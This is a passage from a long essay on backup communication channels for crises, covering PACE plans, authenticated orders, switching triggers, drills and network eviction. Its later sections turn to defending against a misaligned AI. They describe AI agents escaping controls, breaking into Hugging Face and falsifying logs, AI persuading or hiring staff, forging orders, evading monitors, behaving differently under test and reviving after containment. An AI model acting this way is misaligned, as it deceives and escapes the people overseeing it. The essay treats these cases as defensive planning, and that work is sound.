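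Lamport and colleagues gave a similar warning about missile defence. Their procedure can make every computer use the same radar reading, but it can't make the reading correct, so an important system needs several radars. The data centre's members should likewise check whether their approvals rest on different sources. Before a restart, one approval could rest on the developer's logs, another on power readings taken at the meter, and a third on an outside network company's traffic measurements. Each member should write down a judgement before hearing the others, so that the first person to believe a persuasive account doesn't sway the rest.

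## Planning, triggering and rehearsing the switch to other channels

A crisis team may have radios, challenge tables and sheets of secret numbers, but it will lose time if it waits until the phones are suspect to decide which to use. American emergency planners decide in advance with a PACE plan, which sets out primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods. CISA's *Set Your PACE* (2025) describes the primary as the best and intended method, and the alternate as another common but less optimal one. The contingency method may be slower or less convenient but can still work, and the emergency method is a last resort that may cause delays. In an example from Domestic Preparedness, a team uses its everyday radios, then a different radio system, then satellite phones and finally a runner.

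The levels are ordered from most to least convenient, which suits Case 1, but a less convenient level is not necessarily more trustworthy. Staff who find an intruder in their company's chat (Case 2) can move to mobile phones, but in Case 3 that move would help the attacker. An attacker could also jam a good radio link to drive people back to the phones. A plan should therefore state which levels to skip in each case and require the same proof of identity at every level.

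The lower levels may also have to last much longer than planners used to assume. One charged satellite phone is enough for an overnight storm outage, but not for a disruption lasting three months. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) argues that campaigns like Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, can keep access to infrastructure across a region or even the whole country.

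### Finding what the channels share

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four channels has an independent 10% chance of failing in a crisis. All four then fail together once in 10,000 crises. If they also share a power supply that fails in 5% of crises, they fail together in at least 5% of crises, or at least 500 times as often.

Besides power, planners can check whether channels share a login service. Company email and chat often do, so an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to read both, according to IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms*. Personal phones can also fail. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, said that attackers had flooded some chief executives' phones with automated calls and texts until they couldn't use them to talk to their own staff. The article also recommends printing the contact list, since people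 often keep it on the computers they lose access to in an attack.

The following table applies these checks to a fictional electricity company that has a control room and 40 substations and might receive an order to cut the data centre's power.

| Channel | Power | Login | Carrier | Device | Contact details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: internal phones and chat | Office generator | Company login | Leased lines to some sites | Desk phone or laptop | Company directory |
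| Alternate: mobile phones | Phone-tower batteries | None | Commercial network | Personal phone | The phone's memory |
| Contingency: the company's own VHF radio | Batteries and solar panels | None | None | Radio set | Printed card |
| Emergency: drivers with paper orders | Fuel | None | None | Vehicle | Printed map |

The last two rows may be less independent than they look. The radio repeaters may be connected by a line leased from the phone company. The door to the radio room may open only with a card that the company login service checks, and the fuel pump may need a working card network. The planner can find such dependencies by removing one component at a time during a drill and crossing out every channel that stops working.

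#### When only the voices get through

Curry County in Oregon lost its computer network to ransomware on 26 April 2023. Drawing on CISA's account, Pseftis writes in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* that the 911 centre could still take calls and talk to officers by radio. But the dispatch software was down, and staff couldn't look up warrants, number plates, or jail and parole records. Officers couldn't book anyone into the county jail.

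A dispatcher could tell an officer where to go, but not whether the driver he had stopped was wanted. Under a plan that covered only conversation, this would have counted as a success, so each essential record needs its own fallback, such as a printed list or a neighbouring county that can do the search. The electricity company has the same problem with its wiring diagrams, which the control room needs before it can safely tell a crew which switch to open.

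Fremont County, Colorado, had a similar experience in August 2022. Security Magazine reports that ransomware cut the links between its departments and locked out the sheriff's office but did not compromise the state's radio system. In both counties the radio survived because it didn't depend on the county's computers. Neither attacker seems to have tried to impersonate anyone on it, so these cases provide little evidence about Case 3.

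### Intruders who watch the response

Intruders have good reason to read the messages of the people trying to remove them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that LAPSUS$, a gang that broke into several large technology companies, had joined victims' crisis calls and chat discussions to learn how they were responding. Computer Weekly reports that the gang exploited its victims' internal channels "to great effect". In a 2023 advisory, the FBI and CISA warned that another group, Scattered Spider, searched victims' email and chat for discussion of the break-in and often joined response calls. The agencies thought it did so to learn how the defenders were hunting it and to prepare new ways in.

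During a cyber attack in 2025, the British retailer Co-op told its 70,000 staff to keep their cameras on in remote meetings, verify everyone attending, and not record or transcribe Teams calls, according to the BBC's *Co-op cyber attack*. Cameras make it harder for an intruder with a stolen account to listen in unnoticed, and the ban on recordings and transcripts leaves fewer records to steal. But Co-op sent these instructions by internal email, which the intruders may have been reading. Cameras would also be much weaker protection against an attacker who could fake live video.

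The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into phone companies, recorded some calls and took records of who had called whom. Even without listening, someone with those records could see a dozen managers start phoning each other at two in the morning. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which protects the content from the carrier but not from a compromised phone.

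A sudden silence in the company chat can be just as revealing to an intruder. When the response team moves to another channel, it should let routine conversation continue in the chat, without mentioning the intruder or the new channel.

### Deciding when to switch

If a team switches channels too readily, it disrupts work, uses up its secret sheets and eventually starts ignoring alarms. If it switches too late, the attacker reads or forges its orders in the meantime. A useful trigger has to balance these two harms.

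Suppose one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor. Honest callers fail a challenge 2% of the time, by reading the wrong row for example, while impostors fail 95% of the time. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 calls:

- 100 come from impostors, and 95 of these fail the challenge.
- 99,900 are honest, and 1,998 of these fail.

Only 95 of the 2,093 failures, or about 4.5%, involve an impostor. If everyone who failed takes a second, independent challenge, about 90 impostors and 40 honest callers fail again, so a caller who fails twice has about a 69% chance of being an impostor. A third failure would raise that to about 99%.

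The two checks need to be independent. If half the honest failures happen because the caller has last month's table, those callers will fail every time. Two failures in a row are then much more common among honest people, and the probability that someone who fails twice is an impostor is only about 8%. The second check should therefore use a different sheet, or go through a colleague who can see the caller in person.

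The starting probability matters too. If the team already knows that someone is attacking the company, it might assume that one call in 20 is false. A single failure then raises the probability to about 71%, slightly higher than the probability after two failures on a quiet night.

#### Weighing the costs

The probability needed to justify acting depends on what the team would do next. If staying on a hostile channel would do 20 times as much harm as switching unnecessarily, switching makes sense when the probability that the channel is hostile is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. One failure on a quiet night falls just short of that. If staying would do 100 times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 1% and one failure is enough. For a step that would do as much harm as the attack, such as disconnecting a whole plant, the threshold is 50%.

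A control room that authenticates 20 calls a week would see an honest failure about once every two and a half weeks, but two independent honest failures in a row only about once every two and a half years. The control room could reasonably end the call and check again after one failure, and move everyone to the radio only after two in a row.

Other warning signs can mislead in the same way. During an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, its public status page also went down. According to Cloudflare, the page ran on separate infrastructure and failed by coincidence, but the timing led some engineers to suspect that an attack had caused both failures. A plan can reduce such mistakes by listing beforehand which signs count and how much weight to give each.

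An attacker who learns the trigger can also set it off with two deliberately failed calls, so the first steps should be easy to reverse, as with the default actions for lost contact.

### Who may order the switch

In *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, describes how a decision to shut down network access often passes from one manager to the next until it reaches a chief executive or commissioner. If each of four managers takes 15 minutes to find and brief, the intruder gains an hour. Strand wants plans to name the person who can decide and to protect that person from blame if the shutdown proves unnecessary. Without this protection, a night supervisor may have formal authority but still wait for someone more senior.

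Plans also have to give each decision to someone who understands its consequences. Pseftis suggests that a police chief should decide which services must continue and when to work by hand, while the technical manager isolates computers and the owner of a physical system approves changes to it. For example, a technician can safely disconnect an office server, but disconnecting a jail's door controls in the same way could leave prisoners locked in during a fire.

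The electricity company could divide the decisions like this:

- Any employee may end a suspicious call and check it by another channel.
- The shift supervisor, or a named deputy, may move everyone to the radio.
- The supervisor and an engineer at another site must agree before the company disconnects its control systems completely.
- Going back to normal channels takes more approvals and a day's delay.

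People who receive the order to switch need to check it, because a false one could lead them all to a channel the attacker controls. So the supervisor sends a numbered order from the printed plan, with a tag for each site. Like other emergency orders, it can't change the plan, so recipients should always reject a message such as "join this new chat group", whoever seems to have sent it.

Substation staff who can't verify an order to turn on the radio and listen, perhaps because their sheet has got wet, can still follow it, because doing so does little harm if the order is false. They should never accept an unverified order to return to the phones.

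#### What to tell customers

CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), written with the FBI and agencies from four other countries, advises service providers to appoint an incident lead, a communications lead and a single spokesperson, with primary and alternate contacts. It also advises them to say early what they know and what they don't, and to give each update a time. But if they suspect an attack, they should withhold details that could help the attacker.

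The guide also tells companies to set up and test backup channels, such as backup email, text messages, phone trees, radios and conference calls. Most of these would help in Case 2, but few in Case 3. The guide doesn't explain how people on a backup channel should check who is speaking. Joshua Marpet, a consultant whom Alger quotes, calls the advice on openness "useless" because companies will say whatever their crisis communications firms advise unless a law compels them to be open. His criticism seems too harsh for the advice on channels and roles, which a company can follow without admitting anything to the public.

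### A plan for the electricity company

Recent official guidance is much closer to Case 3. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run without outside connections. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises them to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and suppliers will be unreliable and that intruders will already have some access to their control systems. CISA wants them to be able to operate this way for "weeks to months". The Australian Signals Directorate, which began a programme of the same name in 2025, has set a target of three months.

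These two agencies then published detailed advice with the FBI and other partners on 28 July (announced in CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* says operators must "treat any carrier-provided service as untrusted and potentially hostile". If they have to send data over a carrier's lines, they should encrypt it with a separate device rather than trust the encryption built into industrial equipment. They should also arrange emergency communications in advance with staff and any remaining suppliers, and keep a secure paper copy of the plan.

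The guidance includes a five-step example for a fictitious transmission company. The company stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops remote access from inside its own offices. Next it cuts every connection between the office network and the control systems. After that it cuts the less important links to other control networks, including those of neighbouring companies, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The guidance tells operators to define a trigger for each step but leaves the choice to them. For the invented company with 40 substations, the triggers and channels might be:

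| Evidence | How people communicate | What the company disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| One failed challenge | They end the call and check by another channel with another sheet | Nothing |
| Two independent failures, or a manager denies giving an order sent in his name | Orders to substations move to the radio | Remote access to the control systems |
| A confirmed intruder in the office network | The response team uses the radio and meets in person | All links between the office and the control systems |
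| Signs of an intruder in the control systems | Radio only, with drivers for long documents | Links to other companies, then everything else |

Suppose a caller with the supervisor's voice tells a substation engineer at 01:10 to open a switch that feeds the local hospital. The company could respond as follows:

1. The engineer challenges him, and he gives the wrong reply. She ends the call without telling him which letter she expected.
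2. She calls the control room by radio and completes a challenge with a different sheet. The real supervisor says that he gave no such order.
3. He tells a deputy in the same room, takes the printed plan from the safe and sends order 2, "move to radio", to each substation with its own tag.
4. Each substation replies on the radio with a tag from its own sheet. The deputy marks the replies on a paper list and sends a driver to any site that has not answered within 20 minutes.
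5. The technical manager closes remote access. She discusses the break-in only in person or in encrypted radio messages, because the intruder may be listening.
6. The supervisor warns the neighbouring companies and the regional grid operator by shortwave, using sheets they exchanged beforehand.

The hospital keeps its power throughout because nobody acts on the doubtful order. Under the guidance, hospitals and other lifeline services would be "critical customers", whose needs determine how much power the company must be able to supply while it is isolated.

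#### Lasting three months

Staffing the substations gets harder after the first night. Keeping one person at a substation round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Covering all 40 substations would take 168 people, before allowing for holidays or illness. The company might staff only the ten most important sites continuously, with 42 people, and send crews to the others when needed.

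The secret sheets would run out too. If each of the 40 substations receives ten orders a day and sends ten authenticated replies, it uses 1,800 lines in 90 days, or 18 sheets of 100 lines. The whole company would need 720 sheets, and generating them with a die would take 576,000 rolls, at about 800 per sheet. The company could instead generate the numbers on a computer that never connects to a network, accepting the risk of a hidden flaw. It could also reserve tags for orders that would be dangerous to forge, and have drivers deliver new sheets every month.

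Isolating a network doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, whose company sells security products for industrial networks, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that malicious software can act on instructions it received before the operator cut the connection. This is why CISA also wants operators to practise replacing damaged equipment and running systems by hand.

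### Drills

Denis Calderone, a security company executive quoted by Alger, begins his exercises by taking away the client's email, Teams and status page. He says most organisations "completely fall apart at that point". He offers no figures and earns money from such exercises, but an organisation can easily test the claim by turning off its own email for an hour.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tells US federal agencies to exercise their continuity plans every year and test their communications every quarter. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident, while in a functional exercise they carry out some of the tasks. CISA's *Oregon Cyber TTX/FE AAR/IP* (2022) covers an exercise for 911 centres around Lane County that combined the two. Discussion can reveal that two managers each think the other is in charge, but only a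 functional exercise will reveal that the radio's battery is flat.

Pseftis writes that when ransomware hit Dallas in 2023, call takers used backup procedures they had practised, together with radio dispatch. This doesn't prove that the practice helped, since nobody can know how the city would have coped without it.

The electricity company's quarterly drill could go like this:

1. The supervisor sends an authenticated message that a drill is starting and when it will end.
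2. An organiser switches off the company login, the internal phones and the mobile phones of everyone taking part.
3. Staff move to the radio, using only printed contact details.
4. Each substation authenticates one harmless order and replies to it.
5. At some point, a colleague playing an impostor gives a false order and pressures the engineer to skip the check.
6. The organiser records who obeyed, who could not be reached, and how long each step took.

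Drill messages also need authentication. Otherwise an attacker could announce "this is only a drill" during a real emergency, and staff might ignore genuine orders. Using practice sheets in drills avoids using up the live ones, but staff should occasionally open a real sealed envelope to confirm that both sides hold the same numbers.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few may miss some dependencies. Two systems might each pass a separate test only because the other is still running normally. A full test could itself cause an outage, so it would be sensible for a company to start with partial tests at quiet times.

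#### Measuring honest mistakes

Drills can also replace the guesses in the trigger calculation with measured failure rates. If honest callers fail 10% of challenges rather than 2%, the chance of an impostor after two independent failures on a quiet night is 8% instead of 69%. Practice that reduces honest mistakes makes each failed challenge stronger evidence of an impostor.

Measuring this rate well takes many practice calls. One failure in 50 calls gives an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. The company should combine the results of several drills before relying on a precise threshold. It should also expect more mistakes at three in the morning than in an afternoon drill.

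### Returning to normal networks

Going back too early can undo everything, because the intruder may have kept a way in. Hackers who hid a backdoor in SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network-monitoring program, gained access to several US government agencies in 2020. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* insists on completing its steps in order. In simplified form, they are:

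1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the password of the account that vouches for everyone's logins, and reset it again once the first change has spread through the network.
3. Remove known malicious software and reload clean software onto the network equipment.
4. Cancel any login tokens that nobody can account for.
5. Rebuild the computers that the intruder altered.
6. Change all passwords and keys, including those for network equipment.
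7. Separate the cloud accounts from the office network, clean them and cancel their existing logins.
8. Restart every computer and check that each step is complete everywhere.
9. Tell senior leaders what risk remains, so they can decide whether to reconnect.

The double reset is necessary because Windows also keeps that account's previous password, so a login pass forged with it could still work after a single reset. The order also matters, because if staff changed their passwords before the computers were rebuilt, malicious software on one of the computers could capture the new passwords as people typed them.

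Investigators may need evidence from the computers being rebuilt, so someone should copy it before the work starts. Anyone still reading the old email system would see new passwords sent through it, so a manager can give them to staff in person. People who use encrypted apps on new phones have to compare key fingerprints again.

Curry County had to rebuild its entire network. Cejnar Andrews (2023) reported that the county began reconnecting departments only on 30 May, almost five weeks after the attack, with the juvenile department among the first. Of the 70 people who helped with the response, 56 came from outside the county, according to Wild Rivers Outpost. If a whole region had lost its networks at once, few neighbours could have spared anyone. Dallas also restored its services in phases, after checking about 1,900 police and fire devices.

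Starting with a small, less urgent department limits the damage if the intruder is still there, so the electricity company could move its office email back first and keep switching orders on the radio for several more weeks. It should send the all-clear over the radio with valid tags, because an announcement on the restored network would not show that the network is safe. Afterwards it should replace every sheet and table that people handled during the emergency.

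Control systems isolated for three months will also have missed three months of security updates. Staff will have carried files to them on USB sticks, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the machines that scan those sticks for malware may have missed updates too. The company should update the scanning machines and check the sticks and the control systems before reconnecting anything.

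## What a separate human channel achieves against a misaligned AI

The hospital in the last example kept its power because the electricity company's staff had radios and secret sheets that the intruder did not control. A misaligned AI could be a much harder opponent, since it may read most of what people write, act faster than they can and win some of them over. A separate channel can carry genuine orders to the people who are able to stop such an AI and keep some of their plans hidden from it, but the channel can't stop the AI by itself.

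### The argument from hidden plans

Most of the methods described so far protect authentication. An argument circulated on online AI safety forums concerns confidentiality instead. It compares the situation to a chess game in which White sees only its own pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees the whole board. White has to guess where an attack will come from, but Black can prepare for every threat as it develops. People whose phones and email an AI can read are in White's position, but if they can plan in private, the AI has to guess their plans too.

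Without the chess, the argument has three steps:

1. An AI that reads people's plans can prepare for exactly what they are about to do.
2. If they plan on a channel it can't read, it has to prepare for several possibilities.
3. Preparing for several possibilities takes more effort, so it will cover some of them poorly.

How much it helps to keep plans secret from an AI depends on how strong the AI is. As an invented example, suppose people have five ways to stop it and it can block only one. They always fail if it knows which one they will use, but they succeed 80% of the time if they choose at random and keep the choice secret. If the AI can block four, their chance falls to 20%, and if it can block all five, secrecy doesn't help.

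An AI might also predict the choice from people's old messages or published plans. Choosing by die roll prevents this, provided the options are about equally good. Leaks are harder to prevent. If each person who knows the choice has an independent 3% chance of revealing it, a group of ten keeps the secret 74% of the time and a group of fifty only 22%. The 80% chance of success then falls to 59% and 17% respectively. The data-centre operator needs to know only her own order, so keeping the rest of the plan from her reduces this risk.

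Preparations could also deter a misaligned AI, but only if it knows about them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that an AI considering a takeover faces more uncertainty when society is resilient and people have credible ways to contain it. People could therefore publicize the radios while keeping the sheets and the chosen plan secret. Deterrence might still fail, because a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks, as Gruetzemacher notes.

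### Back-ups that don't depend on software

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a case for separate channels that doesn't assume a superintelligent opponent. They consider AI agents that plan and carry out cyber attacks without human direction. States would have reasons to build them for use against power, water and fuel supplies. An agent that escaped could spread copies of itself, or pieces of one copy, across many machines, and defenders might never be sure they had found them all.

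For that situation, Dubber and Lazar recommend manual overrides, paper copies of critical records, manual signalling and recovery procedures that need no network. They expect that these analogue systems may be the only reliable way to communicate if an agent has spread widely. They don't explain how people would authenticate a manual signal, but challenge tables and one-time tags could be used.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They also accept that running one model across distant machines would be slow. But the back-ups would also be useful in an ordinary outage, so the case for them doesn't depend heavily on this forecast. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that much of their advice is old and that organisations have often neglected it because of the cost.

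### What AI agents have done on real networks

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into the software platform Hugging Face. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). They also targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services.

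This incident was closest to Case 2. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents took over a phone network or imitated the responders' colleagues, so a phone call would probably have been a safe way to discuss the break-in. But the falsified logs that VOA reported could have misled everyone on the call. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate to attack a real organisation, but it is weak evidence about how they would perform in Case 3 or Case 4.

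### Exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, has asked officials and analysts to talk through a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator led the meeting.

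In the first half of the exercise, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

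All four groups recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making the usual ways of communicating unreliable. That group concluded that an effective response would need secure and trusted communications. According to the report's summary, however, many participants saw a need for secure communications and back-up systems.

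Only one group out of four raised the problem, even though the scenario was about AI agents spreading through the world's digital systems. The other groups may have assumed that their phones would work, or run out of time. But all four wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI.

The exercise gives another reason to authenticate messages on such a channel. Participants favoured an assertive response if China had launched the attack, but rapid cooperation with China if a rogue AI had. Smith and colleagues report that participants considered these responses incompatible. An AI that could forge messages between the two governments might therefore push them towards a conflict that would keep them from cooperating against it.

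RAND's European exercises dealt with a different threat. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyber attacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Without agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They wanted thresholds, response plans and communication channels in place beforehand.

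These exercises collected the judgements of people discussing invented events. They didn't test whether a radio net would work or whether an official would challenge a familiar voice. They are better evidence of what officials may overlook, such as the state of their own phones.

### An AI that gives no reason to switch

A plan to change channels usually relies on a warning sign, such as a failed challenge, but an AI that hides well may never produce one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study). Detection relies mainly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently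 when tested.

Evidence on monitoring is mixed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, designing a monitor to catch a known incident is easier than designing one to catch the next. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten.

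People can use the separate channel even when they don't suspect anything. Besides authenticating each order, the operator and the director can compare paper lists of their orders in person every Friday. If the AI inserts a false order at a random time, they will discover it after three and a half days on average and a week at most. Regular use would also keep them in practice.

But these checks catch only an AI that forges, alters or blocks messages. An AI that copies itself to another company's servers, or gives the director subtly bad advice, doesn't need to send the operator anything. Detecting such an AI requires better monitoring, and measurements it can't easily falsify, such as readings at a power meter. The separate channel can then protect people's discussion of what they find.

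### Slow channels against a fast attacker

Suppose an AI is spreading, and the number of its copies doubles every hour (an invented rate). The number would grow by about 6% while the director reads out a five-minute order by radio, and about 181-fold during a courier's seven-and-a-half-hour drive. In the July incident, however, the agents reportedly went unchecked for four days, long enough for a courier to make the journey several times.

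Automatic responses can gain time when even radio is too slow. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios reports that the company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on those that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly, mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Against an AI that is actively resisting, he prefers deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in force until people have verified that it is safe to relax. He adds that if nobody can reach the people who control vital infrastructure, a default protocol may have to take over. People would then use the separate channel mainly to confirm the automatic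 step, extend it to other sites and authorise a restart.

Machines could also be designed to stop unless people regularly renew their permission to run. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need much stronger protection against tampering.

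With such chips, a slow channel would be less of a handicap. A courier could bring the operator a month's codes on paper, and she would enter one a day. If she withheld the next code, the machines would stop within 24 hours. Hourly codes would reduce the delay to an hour at most but require 720 codes for a 30-day month. An attacker who stole or destroyed the sheet could also stop machines that the defenders needed.

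### People the AI could persuade or hire

An AI that can't forge the director's orders may try to persuade the director instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports on four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

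The AI's advantage seems to have come from providing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human message length and writing speed. This favours slow channels, because an AI sending 20 words a minute over the radio has little room to overwhelm anyone with arguments. It has even less if emergency messages must be chosen from a printed list.

The experiments used text conversations, and people agree to donate to a charity much more easily than they agree to betray a colleague. But a real attacker could spend months on one person and offer money. Someone it has convinced can also repeat its arguments in a private meeting, where others may trust the arguments more because they come from a friend.

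Forcing the AI to work through people is still an improvement, because people may refuse, change their minds or report what happened. Gruetzemacher describes security work at RAND that aims to close off reliable technical attacks, leaving an AI with uncertain methods such as persuasion.

Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and, to use invented figures, 10% agree to help, 30% report it and the rest do neither. It then has a 25% chance of recruiting one person before anybody reports it, but only about a 1.6% chance of recruiting three, the number needed to shut down the site in the earlier example. If it poses as an ordinary employer, so that 10% still agree but only 5% report it, these chances rise to 67% and 30%. Staff therefore need to know that odd job offers are worth reporting, and to have a way of doing so that the AI can't intercept.

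### Meetings that leave a trace

Meeting in person hides what people say better than it hides the fact that they met. An AI with access to phone locations, street cameras and number-plate readers could see the director and the operator drive to the same village. If both leave their phones at home or switch them off at the same moment, that also suggests a meeting.

It helps to meet on a fixed schedule, even when there is nothing to discuss, because a regular meeting reveals little and an extra one suggests an emergency. Radio stations can also send an authenticated message at every scheduled time, even if it contains only a practice order. If the messages are encrypted and always the same length, an eavesdropper can't tell which ones matter. But the rules against hidden meanings largely prohibit this on amateur frequencies.

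The schedule doesn't hide who belongs to the group, so the AI could identify people to watch or try to recruit. It might also plant a microphone in a room that the group always uses. Choosing the room by lot on arrival makes this harder. People who urgently need to meet may have to accept that the AI will notice the meeting, and they may have to act before it can work out their purpose.

### Defenders without their own AI tools

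Leaving the network protects people's plans, but also cuts them off from software that could search millions of log entries for an intruder. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI.

People could keep using AI tools for analysis while sending orders and checking identities on the separate channel. A tool might suggest which servers to isolate, but a person would check the evidence, and the order would still need approvals and tags. This division would slow the defence, and the defenders would still be at risk if the tool were compromised and deliberately ignored some servers.

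In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread through networks and remove the rogue AI from infected machines. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But it would need enough freedom to beat a less constrained opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict.

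#### A trusted AI on an isolated machine

A less ambitious option is to keep an AI on a computer that never connects to a network. It could help a cut-off team search manuals, translate messages or look for patterns in copied logs, but the team would have difficulty knowing whether to trust it. Like Thompson's compiler, the model could contain a hidden flaw, and nobody can check the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour as they would check source code.

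Testing provides limited reassurance. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. But this holds only for situations like those in the tests, and a model that recognised the tests could behave well during them and misbehave in real use.

A team could take several precautions:

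- Store a copy of the model before any crisis and write down its hash on paper. The hash can later show that nobody has changed the copy, though not that it was trustworthy to begin with.
- Choose an older, less capable model that is still good enough for the work.
- Give the same question to a second model from a different developer, and investigate any disagreement. The models might still share a fault if their developers used similar training data.
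- Ask mainly for answers that people can check, such as the location of a suspicious log entry.
- Keep the answers short, since quantity of information was what made AI persuasive in the experiments.

The rogue AI might also have hidden instructions in the copied logs to make the isolated model mislead its users. The machine should therefore never hold the secret sheets, and nobody should treat its output as an approval. With those limits, an isolated AI could be useful without anyone having to trust it completely.

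### Shutting down the internet

In some emergencies, people might deliberately disconnect the networks. Vermeer examines a global internet shutdown as a way to stop a rogue AI from copying itself or coordinating its copies. He considers three methods, which people could combine.

| Method | What it would take | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that guide traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
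| Shut down the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect physical links | Access to the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables or links within a country |

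Shutting down the domain name system may be the most practical of these, but stored addresses would keep many lookups working for about a day. After that, the loss might inconvenience people more than the AI. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful, although a partial one could disrupt most traffic.

None of the methods would remove the AI from machines it already occupied. As Vermeer points out, people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet. Many phone calls now pass through the same kind of equipment as internet traffic, so they might fail too. By choosing a shutdown, the defenders would put themselves in Case 1 while an intelligent opponent was still active. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, traffic control and many industrial systems.

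Separate channels could make leaders more willing to order such a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to take drastic steps if society can withstand the consequences. A group that has practised on radios loses less when the internet goes down. Vermeer likewise concludes that planning with partners beforehand would make possible local and national responses that no country could improvise alone.

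The shutdown order would need strong authentication, because an AI that had secured its own links could forge it to cripple its opponents. Reconnecting is also dangerous. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that leaves pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and revives the AI when containment measures are about to end. This scenario is speculative, but it is a reason to discuss the timing of a restart on the separate channel rather than announce it in advance.

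Vermeer also examines detonating nuclear weapons high above the earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and finds this probably unworkable. The pulse would also endanger the back-up channels. Long wires pick up more of it, and a shortwave antenna is a long wire, so a spare radio would be safer unplugged and in a metal box.

### Which of the four cases the methods cover

| Case | Methods that can still work | What they leave uncovered |
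|---|---|---|
| 1: networks are down | Radio, mesh networks and couriers | Limited capacity and power |
| 2: an intruder is inside one organisation | Outside phones, radio and meetings | False logs and records |
| 3: public networks are hostile | Direct radio or an isolated mesh with challenge tables or tags, and keys compared in person | Jamming, delay and surveillance |
| 4: devices and some people are compromised | Tags worked out on paper, meetings without devices, and quorums | Too many deceived or recruited members, or shared false information |

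The methods cover Cases 1 and 2 well. They can cover Case 3 for small groups whose members have met and exchanged secrets, but not for the public as a whole. They cover Case 4 only partly, because a quorum fails if too many of its members are compromised.

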